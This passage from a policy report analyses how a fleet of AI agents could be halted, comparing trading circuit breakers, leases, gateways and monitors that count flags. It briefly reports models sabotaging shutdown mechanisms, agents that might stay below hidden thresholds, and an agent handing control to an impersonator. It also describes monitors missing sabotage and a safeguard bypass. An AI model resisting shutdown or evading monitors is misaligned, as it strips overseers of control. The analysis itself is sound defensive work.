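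Without the halt rule, bad news would have to reduce both valuations by $7 to bring the price to $93. With the rule, $5 is enough, because that brings the pessimist's valuation to $93. The halt therefore comes sooner, and the price is more volatile before it as the market shifts from one valuation to the other. In the full model, trading also surges near the limit. A halt rule can still be worthwhile when much of the trading comes from mistaken beliefs, but it hurts investors who have good reasons to trade.

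Chen and colleagues report that their market data support these predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) adds evidence from Chinese shares that hit their own daily price ceilings during the market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards a ceiling grew sixfold when the index came within 3 per cent of a market-wide halt. The sample was small and the shares were approaching an upper limit, so the result provides little evidence about people rushing to sell.

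Evidence from March 2020 is mixed on whether traders rush to sell before a halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the 7 per cent drop that triggers a halt. WFE, the international association of exchanges, examined trading records and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of a rush to sell. WFE has an interest in defending halts, but its data are more detailed than a chart of the index.

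The MWCB Working Group likewise found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. It noted that the index kept falling after the 7 per cent halts, and that on 16 March the index came within a percentage point of the 13 per cent limit without reaching it. On 11 March the index had fallen 6.07 per cent but did not reach 7. One member had served on an SEC advisory subcommittee that in 2016 cited China's experience and recommended raising the first limit to 10 per cent. After seeing the March data, he agreed that the increase was unnecessary.

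These observations do not settle whether there is a magnet effect, which would appear as the index approached a limit. A further fall after the halt is weak evidence of whether people had rushed to sell before it. On 16 March the index crossed the limit one second after the opening, so there was almost no approach to study. The evidence for a magnet effect is stronger for China than for the US. In China the two limits were close together and individual investors did much of the trading.

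Spacing the limits widely should reduce the magnet effect. Another option is to trigger the halt by volatility instead of a price level. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, such a halt attracts the price less, presumably because traders have no fixed limit to trade ahead of. The effect would matter for AI agents only if they knew about a limit and had reason to act before reaching it.

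### Controls on one firm

Trading halts in a single share or the whole market apply to every trader. US and European regulators also require controls that stop only the firm with the problem.

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Before then, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name. The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks on every order before it reaches the exchange. The checks must reject any order that would take a customer past a preset credit limit or the broker past a preset capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or similarity to orders just sent. The broker must control the checks itself, so customers cannot switch them off.

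Such a check takes a tiny fraction of a second and needs no diagnosis. But it works only if the firm connects it to the orders, which Knight Capital had failed to do with its $2 million limit in 2012. The NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists these checks among the market's recent improvements. It is hard to measure how much they prevent, because orders that brokers block never appear in the public record.

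EU rules in force since January 2018 also require a kill function. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one source without stopping the rest. Trading venues must have a kill function too, which they can use when a firm's own systems have failed.

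Unlike many stop buttons, this kill function can recall in-flight actions, in this case orders that the firm has already sent and that are still waiting at an exchange. It cannot reverse an order that has already become a trade.

The same rules include a circuit breaker that disables an algorithm after it has applied its strategy a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This would have little effect on a flaw that makes each copy act only once. Firm-level controls, like the spending ceilings in the pump-seal case, can also miss harm spread over thousands of firms.

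### The conditions behind successful halts

The halts that worked relied on five conditions, and the lack of one or more of them can explain most of the failures above.

Every order for a US share had to pass a point where the halt applied. US shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, but the same price bands and pauses bind all of them, and the market access rule adds a check at the broker. Sterling trading had no such point, so most of the currency market kept running when CME paused.

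The halts were also triggered by a public signal of trouble, falling prices. All the exchanges could see the same prices within moments, and nobody needed to know why they were falling. The signal was imperfect, since a price can fall quickly for good reasons, but it was a single number that was hard to overlook. The buyers in the pump-seal case had no comparable signal.

A short pause usually did little harm, because most investors can wait 5 or 15 minutes to trade, but this depends on the time of day. From December 2026, US exchanges plan to apply price bands overnight as well, between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., when there are few buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets these bands at 20 per cent for most securities and includes no automatic pause. The listing exchange can still halt a share, but trading in it then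 cannot resume until the overnight session ends, when more traders are likely to be present.

Coordination between venues mattered most when one market's prices depended on another's. The exchanges improved their coordination after 2015 and again after 2020, but gaps remain. The trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* argues that shares and futures also need common rules before the market opens, when the coordinated halts do not apply.

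Finally, the exchanges had a set procedure for reopening. After the March 2020 halts, funds were less likely to pause again within half an hour if their exchange extended the reopening auction whenever the price had moved too far. For years, however, the exchanges had different plans for opening on the morning after a 20 per cent fall. They discovered this in 2019 while preparing a test, agreed on a common plan in March 2020, the month of the four halts, and tested it successfully that September.

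## What can stop every copy of an AI agent, and how quickly?

US trading halts work largely because every order for a share passes through a point where the halt applies. A fleet of AI agents has no such point, because its instances run on many companies' computers, act through different tools and reach the model by different routes. Stopping them all may require sending instructions to several places, some of which take much longer to reach than others.

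### Six places to halt an agent

When an agent sends an e-mail, the model only writes a request. The program around the model carries it out, using an account it can access with a password or digital key. The model and the program usually run on servers that belong to different companies. People can therefore stop an agent by cutting off the model's text, stopping the program, blocking its accounts or shutting down the servers.

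Perez lists six places where someone could halt such a system, and the table follows his list. He does not estimate delays, so the delays in the last column are inferred from how each place works.

| Place | Usually controlled by | What stops | What continues | What sets the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | the model's provider | new output | instructions the model has already issued | how fast a block reaches all the provider's servers and resellers |
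| Interfaces to tools and services | the agent's operator | actions through that tool | the program, which may retry or use another tool | the number of tools, and how long existing credentials stay valid |
| The server running the agent's program | the operator or its cloud company | the program | copies started elsewhere | how long it takes to find every server |
| The servers running the model | the model's provider | all answers from the model | programs that have already issued tool calls | how long it takes to disconnect the servers in every region |
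| The hardware | the chip maker or a regulator | all computing on those chips | programs on other machines | under proposed licensing schemes, the time left on the current licence |
| The power supply | the data centre or the electricity company | everything at that site | other sites, and effects already produced elsewhere | backup batteries and generators |

For a fleet that uses a hosted model, the provider has the widest reach, because one block can cut off every instance that calls the model through it. The provider can refuse one customer's requests, or one kind of request, and keep serving everyone else, whereas switching off the model's servers cuts off every customer. Either way, the agents' programs keep running and can still take actions that don't need another model call, such as sending a purchase order the model has already written.

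Tool interfaces allow a more precise halt, but in a large fleet thousands of operators control them. It is sometimes better to block the agents at the service they are using. In the pump-seal case, the pump maker could have closed its ordering system to all 4,000 instances at once, though they could still have booked freight and rented storage space.

Cutting the power to a data centre is a last resort, because it stops every other customer's work there. Perez warns that it may corrupt the logs investigators need to find out what the agents did. Most large data centres also have backup batteries and generators, so someone has to turn those off too.

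The attack on Hugging Face revealed a possible seventh place to stop agents, the channel they use to communicate. Perez notes that the agents in that attack used a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify.

In practice, people often have no working way to stop an AI system. Perez used two language models from different developers to classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle and the system was agentic or did physical harm, the usual obstacle was a lack of technical capacity. This evidence is rough because it relies on language models to assess what could have been stopped and on voluntary reporting of incidents.

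### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

Sending every agent a message telling it to stop is the simplest way to stop a fleet, but it is a weak control even if the agents have no tendency to resist. An agent in the middle of a step will not read the message until the step ends, and then the same faulty model has to interpret it. A model that skips a crucial sentence in a supplier's notice might also skip one in a stop order. In controlled experiments that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

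Agents can also obey too readily. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges to him. A stop order therefore needs proof of who sent it and that the sender is authorized to give it. If an agent judges that by the tone of a message, anyone who can imitate the owner can halt it or take it over.

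It is better to put the control in the program, which is ordinary software. An operator can revoke the program's credentials, close its account or cut its connection, and these measures work whatever text the model produces next. Perez recommends that the agent have no say in whether an order is valid and no way to disable the mechanism that enforces it.

In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice after several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It also said they should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting an agent's network access and its communication with the servers that run the model. These two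 restrictions correspond to the table's halts at the tools and between the program and the model.

The NCSC also advised organisations to keep agents, their supporting systems and the model servers separate from one another where possible, because an agent may discover weaknesses in the controls around it. If the program that enforces a stop runs on a computer the agent can modify, the agent might accidentally disable that program while trying to fix something else.

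Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports another recommendation, that outsiders should easily be able to tell whose agents they are dealing with. This would shorten the search for someone who can stop the agents, a search that took days after the attack on Hugging Face.

The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance. The advice is for organisations that build or run agents, and each organisation can halt only what it controls. "Immediately" does not specify a time limit, so each organisation has to choose its own and find out whether it can meet it.

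People can still tamper with a control that sits outside the agent. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Perez recounts that they discovered the software only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Anyone who gained control of the kill switch for a fleet of agents could halt thousands of businesses, or block a halt when those businesses needed one.

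### How a stop order reaches the instances

A control service can push the stop order to each instance over a connection it keeps open. Connected instances receive it within about a second. Instances that have briefly lost their connection miss it, so the service needs to record which ones have confirmed the order and keep resending it to the rest.

Even a few copies left running can do harm. In the earlier example, 15,000 active copies perform 750 harmful actions a second. If 99 per cent of them stop at once, the other 150 still perform 7.5 a second, or 27,000 an hour. A dashboard showing that 99 per cent of agents have stopped might therefore give operators false reassurance.

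Alternatively, each instance can check a setting at regular intervals (polling). This is slower but simpler, because the control service does not need to know where the instances are. If every instance checks once a minute and the checks are evenly spread, the order to stop takes 30 seconds on average to reach an instance and a minute to reach them all. At 750 actions a second, the instances would take 22,500 more actions before they had all stopped. If they checked every five minutes, they would take 112,500.

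A third method is to check the setting before every action. This is best done at a gateway, a server that all the agents' actions must pass through. Once the setting at the gateway changes, no new action gets through, even if the agent never learns of the order. If 30,000 agents each act every 20 seconds, the gateway makes 1,500 checks a second, which ordinary software can easily handle. Anthropic's internal monitor shows that such a checkpoint is practical at that scale inside one company.

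Engineers often weaken such a check to save time. If the gateway keeps a copy of the setting and refreshes it every 30 seconds, a stop order can again need up to 30 seconds to work. A large operator also needs gateways in several regions, and the order has to reach all of them.

Someone also has to decide whether an instance or a gateway should carry on or halt when it cannot read the setting. A network fault can defeat the stop if it carries on, but can stop healthy agents if it halts. Systems that rely on pushed orders or polling usually carry on, because the lack of an order looks the same as permission to continue.

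### Leases and credentials that expire

A lease reverses that default, because an agent that fails to renew it can no longer act. To stop the fleet, an operator stops granting renewals, and each instance loses its permission when its current lease runs out. This works even for instances the operator cannot find, as long as their tools refuse expired leases.

How much the fleet does in the meantime depends on the length of the lease. Let R be the fleet's harmful actions per second and L the length of the lease in seconds. If the expiry times are evenly spread, the number of active copies falls in a straight line from all of them to none over L seconds. The further actions are again the area of a triangle:

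further actions = R × L / 2

At 750 actions a second, a 30-second lease allows 750 × 30 / 2, or 11,250 further actions. A one-hour credential allows 1.35 million. The table also shows how many renewals 30,000 instances would request, and what share of those instances would stop if the service that grants leases failed for ten minutes.

| Length of lease | Further actions | Renewals per second | Share stopped by a ten-minute failure |
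|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 11,250 | 1,000 | all |
| 5 minutes | 112,500 | 100 | all |
| 1 hour | 1,350,000 | 8 | about 17% |

The last column shows the main drawback of leases. With a 30-second lease, a fault in one service stops every agent within 30 seconds, including those doing useful or urgent work. Everything would stop without anyone deciding to stop it, as in the Ericsson failure of 2018.

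Early renewal reduces this risk. If each instance requests a new lease halfway through the old one, a failure shorter than half the lease does not stop any instance. But at any moment each instance has between half and all of its lease left, or three-quarters on average, so a 30-second lease allows 16,875 further actions instead of 11,250.

Several lease servers are also safer than one, but the stop order then has to reach more of them. If any one of five servers can grant a renewal, the order must reach all five. If each renewal needs approval from three of the five, the fleet keeps running when two servers fail, and the order only has to reach any three to stop it.

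How quickly revoking an ordinary login credential takes effect depends on how the service checks it. Some services check with the issuer each time the credential is used, so revocation works at once. Others accept a signed token, commonly valid for an hour, and check its signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires.

Many credentials never expire, and the operator has to cancel them at every service that accepts them. Cancelling a key may also leave sessions that were already open running. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC recommends short-lived credentials where possible and advises organisations to count keys, access grants and open sessions as part of the damage an agent could do.

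Leases help most against harm that continues. In the pump-seal case, even a 30-second lease would have stopped only the later steps, such as the freight bookings and cancellations.

An expired lease can also interrupt an agent at a bad moment, such as halfway through moving a company's records from one system to another. Interruptions are more dangerous in chemical plants. Perez explains that a running process holds heat and pressure in check, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. Safety standards for machinery therefore distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. Agents could similarly be stopped in two stages. The first stage would prevent an agent from starting anything new but let it save its work and finish a short list of safe operations. The second would remove all access after a fixed time. The list would have to be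 short because a faulty agent could misuse any operation on it.

### Sub-agents, queues and substitute models

An agent can start other agents to handle parts of a task, sometimes on other servers. Stopping the first agent does not necessarily stop these sub-agents, which run as separate programs and may have their own credentials. An agent can also schedule a job to run later, when no agent is active.

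One remedy is a recursive shutdown, in which each agent's program passes the stop order to every sub-agent it started, and those programs do the same. This can be slow if programs pass the order on only after their agents finish the current step. With 20-second steps, the order is delayed by 10 seconds on average at each level and takes about 40 seconds to get through four levels. The shutdown may also fail partway, because if one program has crashed, the agents below it never receive the order.

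It is safer for the platform that runs the agents to keep its own list of every agent and the one that started it. The operator first blocks the creation of new agents, then stops everything on the list, and then checks whether anything is still running. Blocking creation first prevents agents that are still active from starting new sub-agents while the operator is stopping the existing ones.

Another remedy is to give every agent a time limit when it starts. The platform ends the agent when the limit expires, unless a person or an authorised system extends it. Sub-agents have to inherit the limit. Otherwise an agent with ten minutes left could start a sub-agent with a fresh hour, which could do the same, and so on, perhaps indefinitely. Time limits are useful mainly as a backstop for agents that everyone has forgotten about. But they interrupt legitimate long jobs, so people will be tempted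 to set long limits.

In-flight actions are harder to stop because they have already left the agent's systems. In the earlier example, the pump maker's system accepts 100 orders a second, and 39,000 orders could be waiting after a minute. If every agent stopped then, the system would keep processing orders for another six and a half minutes. Emptying the queue would cancel them all, but only the pump maker can do that. Agents would need a recall function at each service they use, like the one EU rules require of algorithmic trading firms.

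Stopping a model can also fail to stop an agent because the agent may switch to another model. Many operators set up their software to use a second model during outages, and the software would treat a provider's emergency stop as an outage. The second model might not have the flaw, although an older version of the same model might. In either case, it inherits the context, including the half-finished plan. If a purchasing agent had ordered ten years' supply of seals, the new model might then book the freight because the order would look like a settled decision.

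Providers could reduce this problem by returning a distinct message that means "stopped for safety" instead of a general error. This would work only for operators who had already set their software to halt on receiving it.

### Copies beyond the provider's reach

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without contacting the developer. The developer cannot block these copies and may not know how many there are or who runs them. Cloud companies can stop the copies on their own servers if they know which model a customer is using. For copies running elsewhere, the remaining options are a public warning or blocks at the services the agents use.

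*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* separates three settings by how far one organisation's control extends. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents in a system and can stop them on its own. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and each controls only part of the system. The third is the open internet, which has no central authority, so control depends on public infrastructure and collective action. A fleet built on a popular open-weight model could span all three settings.

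The Conficker worm, a malicious program, began to spread between computers in November 2008. Perez recounts that containing it took collective action by antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names. They took part voluntarily, and a participant later said that nobody in the group could force anyone to do anything, because anyone who was forced would have quit.

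Hardware controls could stop some open-weight copies. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed in 2024 that AI chips contain a security module and work only while they have a licence key that someone periodically renews. James Petrie and Aarne described a similar lease in 2025, in which the chip's built-in software needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. In a 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie proposed putting thousands of independent security circuits in each chip, which would make the licence check much harder to bypass by tampering.

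These are designs, so there is no record of how well they would work across a large data centre. They would also be poor tools for stopping one faulty fleet, because a chip whose licence has expired stops all its work, including running models unrelated to the fault. If licences last a week and expire at evenly spread times, the chips keep running for three and a half days on average after renewals stop. Licences that last minutes would be fast enough, but a lost connection to the licensing authority could then shut down a whole data centre. Chips already in use without the feature would be unaffected.

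Perez points out that who decides on renewal, and on what evidence, matters as much as the mechanism. Existing chip export controls are not a substitute, because they govern who may acquire a processor, not how it is used afterwards.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026 is a rare case in which a provider cut off a widely used model and the approximate times are public. Nobody had reported a fleet of agents out of control, but the case shows how long one company took to stop serving a model to everyone.

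Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but Fable 5 had added filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave administration officials a report on a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

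An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving details. Both accounts could be true, but it is unclear from them when Anthropic first knew that the government wanted a stop. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

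| Interval on 12 June | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 p.m. call to 5:30 p.m. letter | about 4½ hours | the two sides disagreed about whether to stop |
| 5:30 p.m. letter to 10 p.m. loss of access | about 4½ hours | Anthropic responded to the order and withdrew the models |

The technical delay was at most about four and a half hours if Anthropic started the withdrawal after the letter arrived, and it may have been much shorter. The company also had to decide what the order required. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company could not separate users by nationality. Anthropic's executives were still talking to the administration after learning that the controls were coming. The public record does not show exactly when the company ordered the cut-off or when the first users lost access, so outsiders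 cannot tell how quickly the mechanism itself worked.

The government and Anthropic still disagree about whether the stop was justified. The government said hostile actors might get around the models' safeguards but did not publish a specific finding. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the release seriously enough, and that the order would not have been necessary if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

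Anthropic said the method was narrow and already known, other public models could do the same things, and nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, said the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and the response seemed out of proportion. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

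Turning the models back on took about 18 days. In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method in the report.

Stopping a faulty fleet could be faster than this if the company agreed that its own model was dangerous, because no argument would delay the shutdown. It could also be slower, because Anthropic only had to withdraw a service. The published timeline ends when users lost access, so it is unclear what happened to agents in the middle of a task, how many switched to another model, and how long their queued actions continued.

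### Drills and measured stop times

Companies that sell kill switches for AI agents, such as CrowdStrike, say their products can stop an agent, but someone outside the company would have to measure the results to confirm this. These claims also usually concern agents inside one customer's systems, which are much easier to find than copies spread across thousands of firms.

Internal standards can at least require developers to estimate how quickly they could stop a system. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 calls for developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn off a feature, and how long each change would take to reach every place the system runs, according to Perez. A written estimate is useful, but it can have the same flaws as the system it describes. Cloudflare had a written procedure for the kill switch that caused its outage in December 2025.

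A stand-down drill, in which an operator deliberately halts its agents and restarts them, would give better evidence. It should cover every route by which customers reach the model, such as direct access, cloud resellers and private servers. Some of the test agents should have sub-agents, queued actions and a substitute model, because a drill with simple agents would miss the parts most likely to fail. Tsipursky's proposed test, described earlier, would be a drill of this kind for a single agent with harmless pending tasks.

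Stopping time should be measured up to the last action in the records of the services the agents use, because an agent's status page may show that it has stopped while its orders are still moving through a queue. The slowest instance also matters more than the average, which can hide a few instances that keep running. If 29,990 instances stop within two seconds and ten run for a day, the average is about half a minute.

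Drills also prepare the people who have to act. In February 2026, an escalator at a Boston-area station trapped a man who had fallen. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes, as Perez recounts. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

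The NCSC's earlier guidance asked organisations to work out before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after the incidents of summer 2026 that relying only on detection after the fact would not be enough. A drill would show whether the person chosen to stop the agent still works at the organisation, has the right password and can be reached at night.

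A full drill interrupts every customer's work, so a provider could start with 1 per cent of its instances. This would reveal missing routes, forgotten sub-agents and credentials that last too long, but not problems that appear only at full scale. For example, when 30,000 instances restart together, they all request a new lease within the same few seconds, and a lease server that handles 1,000 requests a second would need 30 seconds to answer them. With 30-second leases, some of the first agents to restart would need to renew before the last had received permission to begin.

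## Who or what should order the halt, and what does a false alarm cost?

Even if a stop order could reach every copy within seconds, a person or a program would first have to issue it. In most of the incidents described earlier, people spent much of the response time deciding whether to do so. Software can decide in a fraction of a second, but it relies on thresholds that someone chose in advance, and it will sometimes stop thousands of businesses needlessly.

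### What an automatic halt could measure

Price alone can trigger a trading halt, but a fleet of agents has no comparable single measure, so a circuit breaker for agents would have to use several signals.

The simplest signal is the rate of actions, such as orders, payments, deletions or messages per second. A fleet that switches from useful to harmful work may act no faster than before, so the breaker should count each kind of action separately. In the pump-seal case, the agents' total activity would hardly have changed in the first minute, while orders for one seal kit went from a handful a day to thousands.

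Spending is just as easy to count, and it roughly indicates the harm. Only someone who sees payments from many firms, such as a bank or a large supplier, could enforce a limit on total spending.

The best sign of a shared flaw is a sudden similarity in what the instances do. Agents at different firms normally do different things at different times. If 2,000 of them order the same part or run almost the same command within a minute, the actions probably have a common cause. Software could detect this by reducing each action to a short description, such as its type, target and amount, and counting the matches. This works even when nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. But agents also act alike for good reasons, such as installing a security fix on the day it comes out.

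Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching how agents use shared resources. Their warning signs include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of a resource, and agents creating new tools or new agents unusually fast. These signs are better suited to detecting an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which agents took over an internal service, than to monitoring a purchasing agent that only places orders.

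The same researchers warn that advanced agents may learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, for example by slowing down a burst of transactions. They recommend varying the thresholds and hiding them from the agents, much as a company does not know exactly what its auditors will check. Secrecy might also reduce the magnet effect found in some trading halts. However, it would prevent an honest operator from knowing whether a large batch of work would trip the breaker. A published threshold would work just as well against a fleet with an ordinary hidden flaw, because that fleet is not trying to evade anything.

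### Ten flags in a minute

Suppose a monitor flags any action that looks suspicious, and each of 30,000 instances has a 1 in 100,000 chance per minute of being flagged for harmless work. The monitor would raise 0.3 false flags a minute on average, or 432 a day, which is too many to halt the fleet for each one.

It is better to halt only when many flags arrive together. If the flags are independent, the number in a minute follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, unconnected events coincide. With an average of λ flags a minute, the chance of exactly x is

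P(x) = e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!

Here e is about 2.718, and x! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to x. With λ = 0.3, the chance of ten flags is about 1.2 in a trillion, and including the chances of eleven or more barely changes that figure. A breaker that counted the flags in each minute and tripped at ten would cause a false halt about once in 1.5 million years.

A synchronised failure looks very different. In the earlier example, 15,000 active copies perform 750 harmful actions a second. If the monitor flags just 1 per cent of them, it produces 7.5 flags a second, and the tenth arrives after about 1.3 seconds. By then the fleet has performed about 1,000 harmful actions. In general,

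harmful actions before the breaker trips = threshold / share of harmful actions flagged

The formula does not include the fleet's speed because a faster fleet also trips the breaker sooner, as long as the flags arrive within the same minute. The actions the agents take while the stop order spreads must be added to the formula's result.

A monitor that catches only 1 in 100 harmful actions is nearly useless for watching one agent, but it could be good enough to detect harmful behavior across a fleet if someone counts the flags from all the instances together. In the pump-seal case, each firm runs one agent, so a firm's own monitor would raise at most one flag. The model's provider could count the flags for everyone who uses the model through its servers, but not for copies that firms run themselves.

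### Normal-looking harm and harmless surprises

Counting flags fails if the harmful actions look normal. If the monitor flags only 1 in 10,000 of them, the fleet performs 100,000 for every ten flags. At 750 actions a second, the monitor raises fewer than five flags a minute, so the breaker may not trip for a long time. The monitor could also miss every harmful action. A purchasing agent's job is to order parts from its firm's usual suppliers, so a monitor that looks at one order at a time has little reason to flag any of them. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agents, it may also misread the pump maker's notice as they did. Only the similarity of the orders, or their total, would reveal the problem.

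The count also fails when a harmless event affects many agents at once, because the flags are no longer independent. Suppose a popular software package gets an urgent fix, and thousands of coding agents replace a protected file, which the monitor treats as suspicious. If this raises the average rate of flags a hundredfold, to 30 a minute, the breaker trips almost every time. Even a tenfold rise, to three a minute, would trip it about once every 900 minutes.

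The figure of one false halt in 1.5 million years therefore includes only those that arise by coincidence. In practice, nearly all false halts would come from shared events, which are common. A higher threshold reduces false halts but lets more harm through, as the table shows for a fleet with 1 per cent of its harmful actions flagged.

| Flags needed within a minute | Time to trip in a real failure | Harmful actions by then | Chance per minute of a false halt during the hundredfold event |
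|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 seconds | 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 6.7 seconds | 5,000 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| 100 | 13 seconds | 10,000 | practically zero |

The threshold can't go much higher if each agent does its harm only once. The 15,000 active copies would then produce about 150 flags in total, so a breaker set at 300 would never trip.

Comparing the agents with others that run on a different model might help to distinguish the two cases. If both groups suddenly start replacing the same file, the software fix is probably the cause, whereas if only one group does, its model is the more likely cause. This check can fail because models from different suppliers sometimes make the same mistakes.

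### How much do monitors catch?

The share of harmful actions that a monitor will flag is hard to know in advance. Some of the few public figures come from Anthropic, which tested how well its automated monitoring detects sabotage by its own agents. Axios reported the results in September 2026, citing the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used 40 simulated attacks and ran ten monitoring trials. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks in every trial and missed 20 in all of them.

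That leaves 12 attacks that the monitor caught in some trials and missed in others. The company's headline figure of 50 per cent of malicious behaviour caught therefore seems to count any attack that the monitor caught at least once. If each attack went through all ten trials, the monitor caught between 23 and 47 per cent of the individual attempts.

These results are less discouraging for a fleet than they look. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of detection would get through ten trials unseen about 90 per cent of the time, so it would probably count as one the monitor never caught. Yet if 15,000 copies tried it at the pace used above, ten flags would arrive within about 1.3 seconds. Ten trials are too few to distinguish a 1 per cent chance of detection from zero, though only the former would allow a fleet to be halted quickly. A tester would need about 300 trials with no detections to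 be fairly confident that the chance was below 1 per cent.

Still, the test involved deliberate sabotage, and a purchasing error doesn't look like sabotage. A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate, which Axios doesn't give. And people trying to defeat a monitor may find weaknesses that a fixed set of tests misses. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since patched.

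According to OpenAI, the monitoring it uses now would have alerted security staff over a day ahead of the break-in at Hugging Face. That would have given people plenty of time to act if they had believed the alert. But on 27 June, OpenAI's staff received a genuine alert and let the run continue.

### What a false halt costs

A halt costs more the longer it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an idle agent costs its operator $20 an hour. A ten-minute pause of 30,000 agents then costs $100,000, and a full day costs $14.4 million. Suppose also that in a real failure each of the 15,000 active copies would do $5,000 of damage once, and that the breaker trips after the first 1,000 have done so. It prevents $70 million of damage. On average, halting is worthwhile when

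chance that the alarm is real > cost of the halt / damage it prevents

This chance only has to exceed 1 in 700 to justify the ten-minute pause, but about 1 in 5 to justify the day-long halt. The same alarm can therefore justify the pause but not the halt.

The harm from a halt does not always grow steadily with its length. Ten minutes without an agent may not matter to a buyer of pump seals but could be dangerous in a hospital. Senator Rand Paul raised this worry when he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Stopping can also do harm directly. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's emergency button without cause may injure the riders. An agent stopped partway through a task could leave a customer charged for something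 nobody has ordered, or a firewall switched off for maintenance and not switched back on.

A fleet-wide halt also removes the usual fallbacks. If one clinic's scheduling agent fails, a neighbouring clinic could take some of its patients. But if both clinics use the same model, they lose their agents at the same time and have to look for temporary staff or a substitute service along with everyone else. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 affected every user in this way.

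An attacker could trigger a false halt on purpose. If ten flags are enough, someone with ten ordinary accounts could have ten agents act suspiciously in the same minute and shut down agents at thousands of firms without breaking into any of them. A low threshold speeds up detection but also makes this kind of sabotage easier. The provider could require flags from many established customers, which would force the attacker to reach those customers' agents, perhaps with a mass e-mail. It could also halt only the kind of action that drew the flags, so a successful attack would disrupt less.

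Tomašev and colleagues point out that any system that can halt a whole market of agents needs some central controls. People or powerful agents who captured those controls could disable them, bypass them or use them as a weapon.

False halts would also reduce support for the breaker. An operator who had lost a morning's work to false alarms three times would have good reason to look for a way around the breaker, such as arranging in advance to switch to a second model.

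### Slow down, restrict, pause, then classify

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for marketplaces in which AI agents trade with one another. The breakers would escalate in stages. The mildest response slows activity by raising the cost of each transaction or limiting how many requests particular fast-moving agents may send. Stronger responses could isolate the agents involved, strictly limit their use of resources, or disable a risky class of tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves. The strongest response pauses all non-essential activity.

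A halt would automatically send the anomaly to analysts. The market would resume full operation only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This rule suits identical agents better than a trading halt that ends after a set number of minutes.

In the pump-seal case, the pump maker's ordering system could have detected several hundred orders for one kit within a few seconds. It could first have slowed orders for that kit to one a second, then held any order that exceeded a year's supply until a person approved it. An employee who read ten of the held orders would have seen that each came from a different firm and was for ten years' supply. A false alarm, for example one set off by a large customer stocking a new factory, would only have delayed orders briefly.

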